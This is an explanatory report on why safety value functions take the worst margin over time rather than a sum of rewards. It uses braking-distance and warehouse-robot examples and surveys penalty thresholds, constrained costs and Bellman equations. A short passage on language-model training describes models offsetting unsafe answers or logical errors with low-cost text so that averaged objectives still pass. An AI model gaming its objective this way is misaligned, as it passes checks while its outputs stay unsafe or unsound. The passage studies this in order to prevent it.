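# Why safety value functions take the minimum over time instead of a sum of rewards, and what this means for remembering past failures

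## What does a safety value function measure?

In control theory and robotics, a safety value function gives each state of a system a number that measures how close the system will come to failure when it is controlled in the best way to avoid failure. If the number is negative, failure is unavoidable. If it is zero or more, some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field and list uses in drones that fly in wind, four-legged robots and race cars that steer by camera.

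Safety value functions come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also estimated safety values with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A safety value function scores behaviour by its worst moment, rather than by adding up rewards over time as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

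### States, actions and policies

A state is everything about the system and its surroundings that, together with the chosen action, determines what can happen next. For a car on a straight road that ends at a wall, the state is the car's distance from the wall and its speed. Distance alone is not enough, because what can happen next to a car 40 metres away depends on whether it is going 30 mph or 70 mph. This requirement is usually called the Markov property. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) defines it as the next state depending only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

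An action is a choice the controller makes at one moment, such as how hard to brake. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If time runs in steps, following a policy from state x₀ produces a trajectory, the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. We assume for now that the current state and action determine the next state.

Real problems need more numbers to describe states and actions. The running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is a small vehicle on a race track. Its state has five components: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. An action has two components, forward acceleration and turning acceleration, and both have limits.

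### Value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer attaches a reward, which is just a number, to each step. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest cumulative reward. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. Discounting favours reward that arrives sooner, and it keeps the total finite when a trajectory never ends. If r(x, u) is the reward for taking action u in state x, the cumulative reward is

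r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + …

A value function gives, for each state, the cumulative reward that a policy will collect from there on. The optimal value function, W(x), gives the most that any policy can collect. Everything after the first term of the sum is γ times another sum of the same kind, one that starts a step later. W therefore satisfies a one-step relation, the Bellman equation:

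W(x) = the maximum over actions u of [ r(x, u) + γ W(x′) ]

where x′ is the state that follows x under u. Suppose a system has a single state and earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The equation becomes W = 1 + 0.9W, so W = 10, which is also what the endless sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … comes to. Where chance affects the next state, the average of W over the possible next states takes the place of W(x′), as in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024). Many papers attach values to pairs of state and action instead and write them Q(x, u). The value of the state is then the largest Q among its actions.

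The Bellman equation lets a computer find W by comparing neighbouring states, without listing every trajectory. Safety values also obey a one-step equation, with a minimum in place of the sum.

### The failure set and the safety margin

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, it contains every state in which the car hits the wall. On the race track of Wang and colleagues, it contains every state in which the vehicle is off the track, turns too sharply, or moves faster than 1.5 or slower than 0.1 metres per second. Because of the minimum speed, this vehicle cannot stay safe by parking and must be able to keep driving round the track.

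A safety margin, l(x), assigns each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. It is often a signed distance, meaning that its size is the distance to the boundary of the failure set. If there are several ways to fail, the overall margin can be the smallest of the separate margins.

Choosing the margin takes some judgement. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that swerve round an obstacle on a slippery road, where a driver can miss the obstacle and still spin off. Its margin has one part for the gap between car and obstacle and another for the stability of the chassis. These have different units, so the researchers rescale them to a similar size and combine them with a smooth formula that stays close to whichever is worse. The size of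 a margin therefore partly reflects the designer's choice of scale, but rescaling by a positive factor never changes its sign, which shows whether a state counts as a failure.

### The safety value and the safe set

The worst margin of a trajectory is the lowest safety margin along it. It is negative exactly when the trajectory enters the failure set at some time. The safety value of a state x is the best worst margin that any policy can achieve from x onward:

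V(x) = the maximum over policies π of the minimum over times t ≥ 0 of l(xₜ), where x₀ = x

The formula finds the lowest margin along each policy's trajectory from x, then takes the highest of these minimums. (Papers often write "supremum" and "infimum" for maximum and minimum, to cover cases in which a trajectory or a series of policies approaches a number without reaching it.) The order matters because a system has to follow one whole trajectory. If one route passes through the failure set only at the first step and another only at the second, both routes fail, even though one of them is clear at each step.

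The safe set contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0, from which the system can avoid failure forever. Wang and colleagues point out that it is the largest such set, because failure is unavoidable from any state with a negative value. V also measures how close the system will come to failure under the best policy. If l is a distance in metres, a value of 0.5 means that the system will at some point be only half a metre from failure, even under that policy.

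The minimum runs over all times from the present on, so V(x) can never exceed the current margin l(x). Some researchers use a limited horizon instead, as Jiang and colleagues do when they compute whether the car can stay safe. A longer horizon adds moments at which something can go wrong, so it can only lower the value or leave it unchanged. For many systems the value converges as the horizon grows, because once the controller has had time to get clear of danger, extending the horizon doesn't lower the minimum further.

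### A car that is not in the wall yet

A state can lie outside the failure set even when failure is unavoidable from it. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 mph, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

The typical braking distances in Britain's Highway Code, reprinted in the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), can show where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies. For a car 40 metres from a wall that it cannot steer around, let the margin be the distance left to the wall, with a negative number for a collision. The best policy is to brake at once, so the worst margin is the distance left when the car stops.

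| Speed | Braking distance | Safety margin now | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 14 m | 40 m | 26 m |
| 50 mph | 38 m | 40 m | 2 m |
| 70 mph | 75 m | 40 m | negative |

All three cars have the same margin, and none has hit anything. But the car at 70 mph would need another 35 metres to stop, so its value is negative. The way the designer scores a collision affects only how far below zero the value is.

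The table assumes that braking begins instantly. The Highway Code adds 15 metres at 50 mph for the driver to react, which brings the total to 53 metres and moves the second car out of the safe set. A safety value therefore applies only to a particular system, including its brakes and the delay before braking. The Highway Code's figures for 20 to 60 mph date from 1959, and a car with better brakes would have a larger safe set.

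Castellano and colleagues divide the states into the failure set, the states outside it from which failure is certain, and the "persistently safe" states. Other papers use different terms. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots with different bodies, calls all the states with a negative value the "backward reachable set". *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the safe set is also known as the viability kernel.

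No action leads from a doomed state back into the safe set. If one did, the system could take it and then stay safe, so the state would not have been doomed. From a safe state, at least one action leads to another safe state. The last chance to prevent a failure therefore comes at the edge of the safe set, possibly long before the failure. The same reasoning applies to Rule 126 of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, which says that drivers should keep to a speed at which they can "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear".

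Wang and colleagues show the effect on the race track by plotting the safe positions at several speeds. The safe region shrinks away from the track boundary as speed increases, because a faster vehicle needs more room to slow down or turn.

Engineers use this in a safety filter, which checks each proposed action against the safety value. If the action leads to a state with a value of zero or more, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. A filter that checked only the current margin would let the car at 70 mph keep going.

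### The logic behind the minimum

A trajectory is safe if it stays outside the failure set at every time. The minimum captures this condition because the margins along a trajectory are all nonnegative exactly when their minimum is nonnegative. Since V(x) is the maximum of this minimum over policies, V(x) ≥ 0 exactly when there is a policy that keeps the system outside the failure set at every time. Hsu and colleagues define the safe set by a condition of this form, without using margins. A margin with only two values, 0 outside the failure set and −1 inside, would also work, and Castellano and colleagues in effect use one. The minimum of a two-valued margin shows only whether the trajectory ever fails, while the minimum of a graded margin also shows how close it comes to failing.

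*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines this kind of requirement, called a safety property, for programs that run concurrently and share resources. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. One of the paper's examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in a critical section of code at the same time. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a point such that the states up to that point, followed by any continuation, also violate P.

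Under this definition, a violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. "Never enter the failure set" meets both conditions, because a trajectory enters the set at a particular time and no continuation can undo that. The minimum over time works the same way. Once the margin has reached −1, the trajectory's minimum is −1 or lower, however large the later margins are.

Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, the requirement that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as a program finishing. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any beginning, because the good thing may happen later. They prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. The safety value covers only the safety property. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot can usually stay safe by standing still forever. Requiring it to also reach a target, without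 entering the failure set first, makes the task a reach-avoid problem.

In Alpern and Schneider's sense, the doomed car has violated nothing until it hits the wall, because "any continuation whatever" includes continuations that no real car could follow, such as stopping instantly from 70 mph. The safety value combines their kind of requirement with the physics of the system, so it turns negative as soon as no physically possible continuation is safe.

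### Signs

In this report, a positive or zero margin or value means safe, and a negative one means failure. Wang and colleagues and *CrossSafe* use the same convention. Many papers use the opposite one. Jiang and colleagues use negative numbers to mean free of collision, and Hsu and colleagues give failure states positive numbers. In such papers the best policy minimises the maximum over time. Reversing every sign converts one version into the other.

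The survey by Ganai and colleagues uses a safety function that is positive in the failure set and zero everywhere else, so a trajectory that misses an obstacle by a centimetre scores the same as one that misses it by a kilometre. Reversing the sign gives the right safe set, but it cannot recover how far each trajectory stayed from failure.

### Two routes

From here on, we will use the example of a robot that has to cross a warehouse where people are working on a strip of the floor. That strip is the failure set. The robot can physically drive into it and out the other side, but it must never do so. It starts with a margin of 2 and can take a short route or a long one.

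| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and ever after | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Long route | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The short route crosses the strip at step 1 and then leads to the more open part of the building, where the robot's margin stays at 4 from then on. The long route goes around the strip, where the margin drops to 1 for two steps and never rises above 3.

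## Why not add up rewards and penalties?

From the start to step 3, the margins on the short route add up to 2 − 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and those on the long route add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7. A robot that maximises the sum will drive through the strip where people are working, while a robot that maximises the worst margin will go around it. Counting more steps widens the gap between the sums by one point for each step after step 3.

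In a sum, good moments make up for bad ones. If the robot runs into someone on its way to the open floor at the far end of the warehouse, the high margins there outweigh the −1 from the collision, though they do nothing for the person it hit. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, described this problem in 2019 when it covered a paper by Jaime Fisac, Neil Lugovoy and colleagues. It explained that ordinary reinforcement learning is poor at enforcing a rule that must hold at every moment, because an agent will break the rule now if doing so earns it more reward later.

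Designers usually reward progress on the task and subtract a penalty for failure, rather than adding up margins, but the arithmetic works the same way. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is its margin, less a penalty p for the step inside the strip. The four-step totals are then 9 − p through the strip and 7 the long way round, so the robot takes the long way if the penalty is above 2. If the robot goes on collecting rewards forever, the penalty has to exceed about 19 with γ = 0.95 and about 99 with γ = 0.99. The penalty needed depends on how much the robot can gain by failing, which the designer may not know in advance.

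### Failures that come late

On the short route, the failure comes before the gains. Often the gains come first, as when a driver speeds up, benefits at once and crashes later. Discounting then makes it easier for the gains to offset the penalty for failure. A penalty p that falls k steps from now counts for only γᵏp today, so it outweighs an immediate gain R only if p is larger than R/γᵏ. The table shows how large the penalty must be, as a multiple of the gain.

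| Discount factor | Failure in 10 steps | Failure in 50 steps | Failure in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 13 | 169 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 194 | about 38,000 |

If a controller acts ten times a second, 50 steps is five seconds. With γ = 0.95, the penalty for a crash five seconds away must be about 13 times the gain from causing it just to offset that gain. Such delays are common in safety problems, since failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. The minimum over time, as defined so far, weights every moment equally.

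### Caps on cumulative cost

Another approach keeps separate accounts for reward and failure. Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(x), which is zero in acceptable states and positive in unacceptable ones. The task is then to

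maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ), subject to the expected value of Σ γᵗ c(xₜ) being at most d

where d is a cap that the designer chooses. However large the reward, it cannot buy a policy that goes over the cap.

A cap above zero still allows some failures, though. Suppose each trajectory can enter the failure set at most once, with a penalty of 1 and no discounting. With a cap of 0.1, a policy that fails on one trajectory in ten is acceptable, and if failing increases the reward, the best policy will fail that often. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually set the cap above zero, and argue that such a cap is not enough for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

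Discounting can also make a cap on failure looser than it looks. In an example from *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), an agent can either stay put for no reward or take an action that earns 1 but leads to failure. With γ = 0.1 and a cap of 0.01, the best policy takes the failing action 10 per cent of the time, because the failure comes a step later and so counts for only a tenth as much.

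Offsetting can also happen between separate cases. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), a paper on training language models. In their example, a model answers two prompts, and a positive cost means that an answer is unsafe. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a cap of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was already under the cap, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Capping the average cost made the model no safer. When they replaced each cost with the larger of the cost and zero, so that very safe answers could not offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

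The order of clipping and averaging matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) averages the costs first and penalises only the amount by which the average exceeds the cap. It proves that if rewards never exceed R in size, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps this excess below ε. But a low-cost answer can still offset a high-cost one, and the paper states that its method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer. It gives the reason that constraining the worst answer would make the optimisation brittle.

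Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that good steps can offset bad ones within a single answer. They train small language models to solve mathematics problems while staying close to the reasoning of a larger "teacher" model. The usual method rewards correct final answers and subtracts a penalty for steps that are unlikely under the teacher model. A model can then make a serious logical error and compensate with long stretches of routine text that closely match the teacher. Zimmer and colleagues instead require the average penalty from the start of the answer to stay under a limit at every step. If the limit is d, limiting only the average over all 1,000 steps of an answer would allow a single error a penalty as high as 1,000d. Under their rule, the penalty for an error at step 10 can be at most 11d. Low penalties on earlier steps can still offset a late error, so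 their rule is weaker than a minimum over single steps.

In one test, a small penalty weight gave 74 per cent correct answers, but none of them stayed within a set limit on departures from the teacher. A weight a hundred times larger brought 84 per cent of answers within that limit but cut the share of correct ones to 67 per cent. The worst-case rule gave 76 per cent correct answers, with 84 per cent within the limit. The gain in sound reasoning was smaller. According to a language model that graded the steps, 66 per cent of answers under this rule were correct with valid reasoning, compared with 64 per cent for the best penalty weight.

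### When a penalty is large enough

However, Massiani and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set. These policies also collect as much reward as any safe policy can.

The proof compares the best that a doomed state can offer with the worst that a safe state can offer. Let G be the most discounted reward that a system can collect between leaving the safe set and failing, and let T be the longest time it can put off the failure. The penalty then counts for at least γᵀp, so a doomed state is worth at most G − γᵀp. Let L be the lowest value, over all safe states, of the best safe policy. Leaving the safe set can never pay if G − γᵀp is below L, which means that

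p > (G − L)/γᵀ

The full formula also has a term for the reward on the step that leaves the safe set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95 and T is 50, the formula gives about 255, and any larger penalty is enough for any such task.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with no element of chance.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The system stops when it fails. If it can carry on and collect more reward, as the warehouse robot can, the result still holds with a larger penalty.
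- There is a limit, the T in the formula, on how long any doomed system can put off failure.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Every system with finitely many states meets it, but in many models with smooth motion, a system that starts just outside the safe set can delay failure arbitrarily long. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are often unrealistic in this respect and that real systems usually fail within some limited time.

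The discount factor affects the penalty threshold in two ways, which the paper illustrates with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains 1 per unit of time while it is falling off the edge. It breaks when it lands. For the shelf length, speed and discount rate plotted in the paper, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 when the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 when it lasts five. A short-sighted robot needs a large penalty because it barely counts the landing. A very far-sighted robot also needs a larger penalty, because it counts more of the losses on the way to the far end. The paper's practical advice is that if one unsafe state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

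The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed values for a simplified satellite with a weak thruster, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the desired orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave the same reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to certain failure. With a reward that penalised high speeds and use of the thruster, it had to be 136.

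A large penalty cannot replace a positive cap on failure. In the single-choice example, failing is the best action if the penalty is below 10, and staying put is best if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two are equally good, so every policy is optimal, from one that never fails to one that always does. The theorem therefore covers the requirement that failure never happens, which the safety value also expresses.

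Zimmer and colleagues prove that no single penalty weight gives the same best policy as their worst-case rule for all rewards and costs. This is compatible with the theorem, because the penalty that suffices there depends on the rewards and the system. Their method also maximises a sum, and it gives a fixed negative reward once an answer has broken the rule. The guarantee holds in the limit as the size of that negative reward grows without bound.

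Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for tasks that involve chance. They consider tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe final state, and they call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C

or the size of the lowest reward, if that is larger. D is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy that does end it. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as chance takes over. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1, D is 50 and C is 1, the penalty is 55. If C is 0.5, it is 110.

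An example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues shows why the length of the task matters. An agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches an ending, and the unsafe ending is closer than the safe one. If the penalty for the unsafe ending is also only 1, the best policy is to go straight there, because this stops the losses sooner. The safe ending becomes the better choice only when the penalty is above 2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty below their formula gives an unsafe policy, but some smaller penalties were enough in their experiments, so the formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty.

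Neither D nor T is easy to find for a real system. Larger penalties are also safe in theory, so a designer might choose a very large one, but this makes learning harder. In a small grid world with a lava pit, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes that large penalty coefficients can make training updates noisier and the policy overcautious.

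Common training methods can break the theorem's conditions too. Many reward the policy for choosing actions partly at random, so it takes every action, including unsafe ones, with some probability. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty then gives exactly the safe policy, though a large enough one comes as close as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as under the constraint. The earlier theorem also assumes exact values. When a neural network estimates them, changing the estimate for a doomed state can alter the estimates for safe states nearby. In 2021, Massiani and colleagues left open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

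### An early comparison

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective on a reach-avoid problem. A simulated particle, which moved upwards at a constant rate and could steer only left or right, had to reach a target box without hitting any of three obstacles. One version learned from a sum, with a reward of 1 in the target and a penalty of either 0.1 or 1 in the failure set. The other learned a reach-avoid value, which uses minimums and maximums over time. The researchers trained each version 50 times and tested it from 1,281 starting positions.

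The sum gave a reasonable set of successful starting positions only with the penalty of 1. Even then, the particle often passed close to the obstacles, because this kind of sum does not penalize near misses. The reach-avoid version ended with a higher success rate than the sum with the larger penalty and learned much faster than the sum with the smaller one.

Hsu and colleagues then put two thin obstacles in the particle's way. At first, training episodes continued after a collision and stopped only when the particle reached the outer boundary, and the policy trained on the sum was right only for starting positions near the target. A particle crosses a thin obstacle quickly, so it incurs few penalties and can still collect the reward behind it, like the robot on the short route. Ending each episode at the first collision improved the results, especially at the sides, but particles that started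 below the obstacles still ran into them. The reach-avoid version was right almost everywhere.

When a collision ends the episode, no later reward can offset the penalty, so offsetting cannot explain the remaining errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changed so abruptly at the obstacles that the learner had trouble carrying the penalty back to the positions below them. The discount factor may also have contributed. It was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid version, so an event 50 steps away kept about 8 per cent of its weight in the sum and more than 99 per cent in the reach-avoid version. The experiment shows that a plausible sum can go wrong, but it does not isolate the effect of replacing the sum with a minimum.

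More recent work has made sums of this kind more reliable. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter on an ordinary discounted sum. The learner gets 1 for each safe step. At the first failure it gets −1/(1 − γ), and the episode ends. If the failure comes after T safe steps, the total is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, the total is −20 for an immediate failure, about 16.9 for a failure after 50 safe steps and 20 if the system never fails. The total always rises with the time to failure, so the learner has no reason to fail early, unlike in the example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues. A separate policy handles the task, so there is also no task reward to offset a failure. The value indicates how long the system can expect to last, but not how far from failure it will stay.

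### Sums that cannot be offset

The simplest way to prevent offsetting is to leave out every positive term. Let c(x) be zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, for example the margin where that is negative and zero otherwise. Then define

Z(x) = the maximum over policies of c(x₀) + γ c(x₁) + γ² c(x₂) + …

No term is positive, so nothing can cancel a negative one. The sum is zero exactly when the trajectory never enters the failure set, and Z(x) = 0 exactly when x is in the safe set. The short route scores −γ and the long route scores 0, so the long route is better for any positive discount factor, and no one has to choose a large enough penalty to make it so.

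Ganai and colleagues (2023) use positive costs and prove that a policy's expected cumulative cost is zero exactly when the policy keeps the system safe from then on. Wherever a safe policy exists, they maximise reward while requiring the cumulative cost to be zero. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a cap of zero, so the objection to positive caps does not apply.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, do the same in continuous time, where an integral replaces the sum. They work out in detail the case of a system that tries to reach a set, with a running cost that is zero outside the set and negative inside it. The value is negative exactly when the system can reach the set before the time limit. For a system that tries to avoid the set, they replace the minimum over actions with a maximum. Discounting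 multiplies each part of the integral by a positive number, so it changes the size of the value but not whether it is zero. Their discounted Bellman operator is also a contraction, so repeated updates approach a single solution. Where the next state is uncertain, a suitable sum can equal the probability of failure.

These sums do not measure the margin before failure. In the braking example, Z is zero both for the car with a safety value of 26 metres and for the one with a safety value of 2 metres, even though the second car has almost no room for error. A designer who wants a buffer of 5 metres could count every margin below 5 as a failure and compute a new sum, but each different buffer would need another sum. One safety value is enough for all of them, because V(x) ≥ 5 exactly when some policy keeps the margin at 5 metres or more, and the same holds for any other buffer.

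A related difficulty is that every safe state has a value of exactly zero, while a state that leads to a distant failure may have a value only slightly below zero. With γ = 0.95, a failure of depth 1 that lasts one step and comes 200 steps from now contributes about −0.00004. In the satellite example with the simple reward and a penalty of 1, only thresholds between −0.0054 and 0 separated safe choices from unsafe ones. An exact calculation can distinguish values this close, but a small error in a learned estimate can hide the difference.

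On the other hand, Z depends on how long and how deeply a system fails. Suppose two trajectories reach a margin of −1 at step 1, but one stays there for a single step and the other for 100. Their worst margins are the same, but with γ = 0.95 their sums are −0.95 and about −18.9. The difference matters when a system is already in trouble and can still limit the damage. Ganai and colleagues point out that a policy trained only on the worst moment can go on committing any number of smaller violations. Such a policy also gets little guidance during training, because an improvement anywhere except at the worst moment leaves the score unchanged. They therefore minimise cumulative cost from states where no policy can avoid a violation. They prove that with a discount factor close enough to 1, this brings a deterministic system back to states from which it can stay safe, whenever that is possible.

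Some sums can therefore express the requirement never to fail. The remaining objection to mixing task rewards with penalties is that the penalty must exceed a threshold that the designer can rarely calculate. One-sided sums avoid this problem, but they give the same score to a system that barely avoids failure and one that stays far from it. The minimum distinguishes between these cases and needs no penalty, but it ignores how long a failure lasts.

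## How does the minimum over time become a one-step equation?

The definition of the safety value compares whole trajectories, and there are far too many to check one by one. A robot with three possible actions has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to spend 100 steps. A Bellman equation avoids this problem, as it does for cumulative reward:

V(x) = min{ l(x), the maximum over actions u of V(x′) }

where x′ is the state that follows x under u. The safety value is either the current margin or the best safety value available at the next step, whichever is lower.

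### Splitting the minimum into now and later

Assume again that the current state and action determine the next state. The worst margin of a trajectory that starts at x is the lower of two numbers, the margin now and the lowest margin later:

min over t ≥ 0 of l(xₜ) = min{ l(x), min over t ≥ 1 of l(xₜ) }

The controller cannot change l(x), because the system is already in x. It can choose an action, which leads to some state x′, and how to continue from x′. If m is the worst margin along that continuation, V(x) is the maximum of min{l(x), m} over all actions and continuations.

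Raising m never lowers min{l(x), m}, so the controller can pick the continuation with the highest m without considering l(x). The highest m available from x′ is, by definition, V(x′). This relies on the Markov property, which means that what can happen after x′ does not depend on how the system got there. The controller therefore only has to choose the action that leads to the highest V(x′), which gives the equation.

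Sums have the same property. In the ordinary Bellman equation, r(x, u) + γm also rises when m rises, so the best continuation is again the best one to combine with the current reward. Jones and Peet (2020), in *A Generalization of Bellman's Equation with Application to Path Planning, Obstacle Avoidance*, study scores that can be computed backwards from the last step, combining each step with the result for everything after it. They show that, under some technical conditions, a one-step equation holds if a higher later result never lowers the combined score. They call such scores "monotonically backward separable" and prove that sums are a special case. The minimum over time is another. A product of numbers that may be negative does not qualify, because multiplying by −1 turns the best continuation into the worst.

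Unlike a sum, which always rises with m, the minimum stops rising once m passes l(x). Suppose the warehouse robot has taken the long route and reached the open floor, where it can keep its margin of 3 or drift to a spot with a margin of 2. Its worst margin since the start is 1 either way, so both choices are optimal for the whole trip, but drifting is not optimal from the open floor onward. Bellman's principle of optimality, read strictly, requires every later part of an optimal trajectory to be optimal too. Molina, Rapaport and Ramirez (2022), in *Equivalent formulations of optimal control problems with maximum cost and applications*, note that worst-moment problems in discrete time do not satisfy the principle.

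The one-step equation still holds, because it requires only one optimal policy whose later parts are also optimal. One such policy always moves to the next state with the highest value. By the equation, V(x) is at most the highest V(x′), so the value never falls under this policy. The margin at each state is at least that state's value, so the margin never drops below the value at the start.

### The two routes, worked backward

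To apply the equation to the warehouse robot, start from the far ends of the two routes and work back. On the open floor the margin stays the same forever, so the value there equals the margin. (This comes from the definition of V. The equation alone reads V = min{3, V} at the end of the long route, which any number up to 3 satisfies.)

| State | Margin | Best next value | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
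| Long route, step 3 onward | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Long route, step 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Long route, step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short route, step 2 onward | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Short route, step 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the robot chooses between a next value of −1 on the short route and 1 on the long route:

V(start) = min{ 2, max(−1, 1) } = 1

The robot takes the long route. The margins of 4 beyond the strip don't raise the short route's value, because its minimum margin is −1, at step 1. But the value at step 2 of the short route is 4, because V depends only on what lies ahead.

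Most systems have no convenient end to work back from. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with V₀(x) = l(x) in every state and repeats the update

Vₖ(x) = min{ l(x), the maximum over u of Vₖ₋₁(x′) }

After k updates, Vₖ(x) is the highest worst margin achievable over the next k steps, so each update extends the horizon by one step. At the robot's starting state, V₀ is 2, and V₁ and all later values are 1. For systems with continuous states, the computer stores values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them.

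### Continuous time

Real robots and cars move continuously. Let V(x, t) be the best worst margin between time t and a final time T, and let f(x, u) be the rate at which the state changes under action u. In a short time Δt, the state moves from x to about x + f(x, u)Δt. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides of the one-step equation gives

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), max over u of [ V(x + f(x, u)Δt, t + Δt) − V(x, t) ] }

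A minimum of two numbers is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero. Dividing one of them by Δt does not affect this. As Δt shrinks, the change in V divided by Δt becomes a rate of change, and the equation becomes

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }, with V(x, T) = l(x)

where ∇V contains the slopes of V in each direction of the state space. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality. Because l(x) − V(x, t) cannot be negative, the value never exceeds the current margin. The other expression is the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory under the best action. It cannot be negative either, so the best action never lets the value fall. At least one of the two must be zero. If the margin is above the value, the worst moment is still to come, and the best the controller can do is hold the value constant. The value can rise only when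 the margin equals the value, which means that the worst moment is now.

In the braking example, the car at 30 mph is 40 metres from the wall and has a value of 26 metres. While the driver brakes as hard as possible, the margin falls from 40 to 26 metres and the value stays at 26. If the driver keeps going at 30 mph instead, the value falls by about 13 metres a second and reaches zero in just under two seconds. Once the car has stopped, its margin and value are equal.

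V often has kinks where its slope is undefined, for example at states where swerving left or right is equally good. Mathematicians therefore look for a "viscosity solution". At a kink, they test the equation using the slopes of smooth functions that touch V from above or below.

The objective is older than its use in robotics. E. N. Barron and H. Ishii studied it in *The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost* (1989), where the task is to keep the highest cost along a trajectory as low as possible. Reversing the signs turns this into the safety problem. Molina and colleagues place Barron and Ishii's paper among those that describe the value with a variational inequality, and they use the same kind of objective in an epidemic model. Barron later treated two-player versions in *Differential games with maximum cost* (1990).

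### Adding an adversary

A controller rarely knows everything that will affect the system. Wind may push a drone, or another driver may turn without warning. The standard approach treats such influences as an opponent who picks a disturbance d, within fixed limits, to make the worst margin as low as possible. The one-step equation becomes

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }

where x′ now depends on both u and d. In continuous time, the maximum over u of ∇V · f(x, u) becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d). If someone could shove the warehouse robot off the long route and into the strip at step 1, the value of that route would fall to −1 or lower, and so would V(start).

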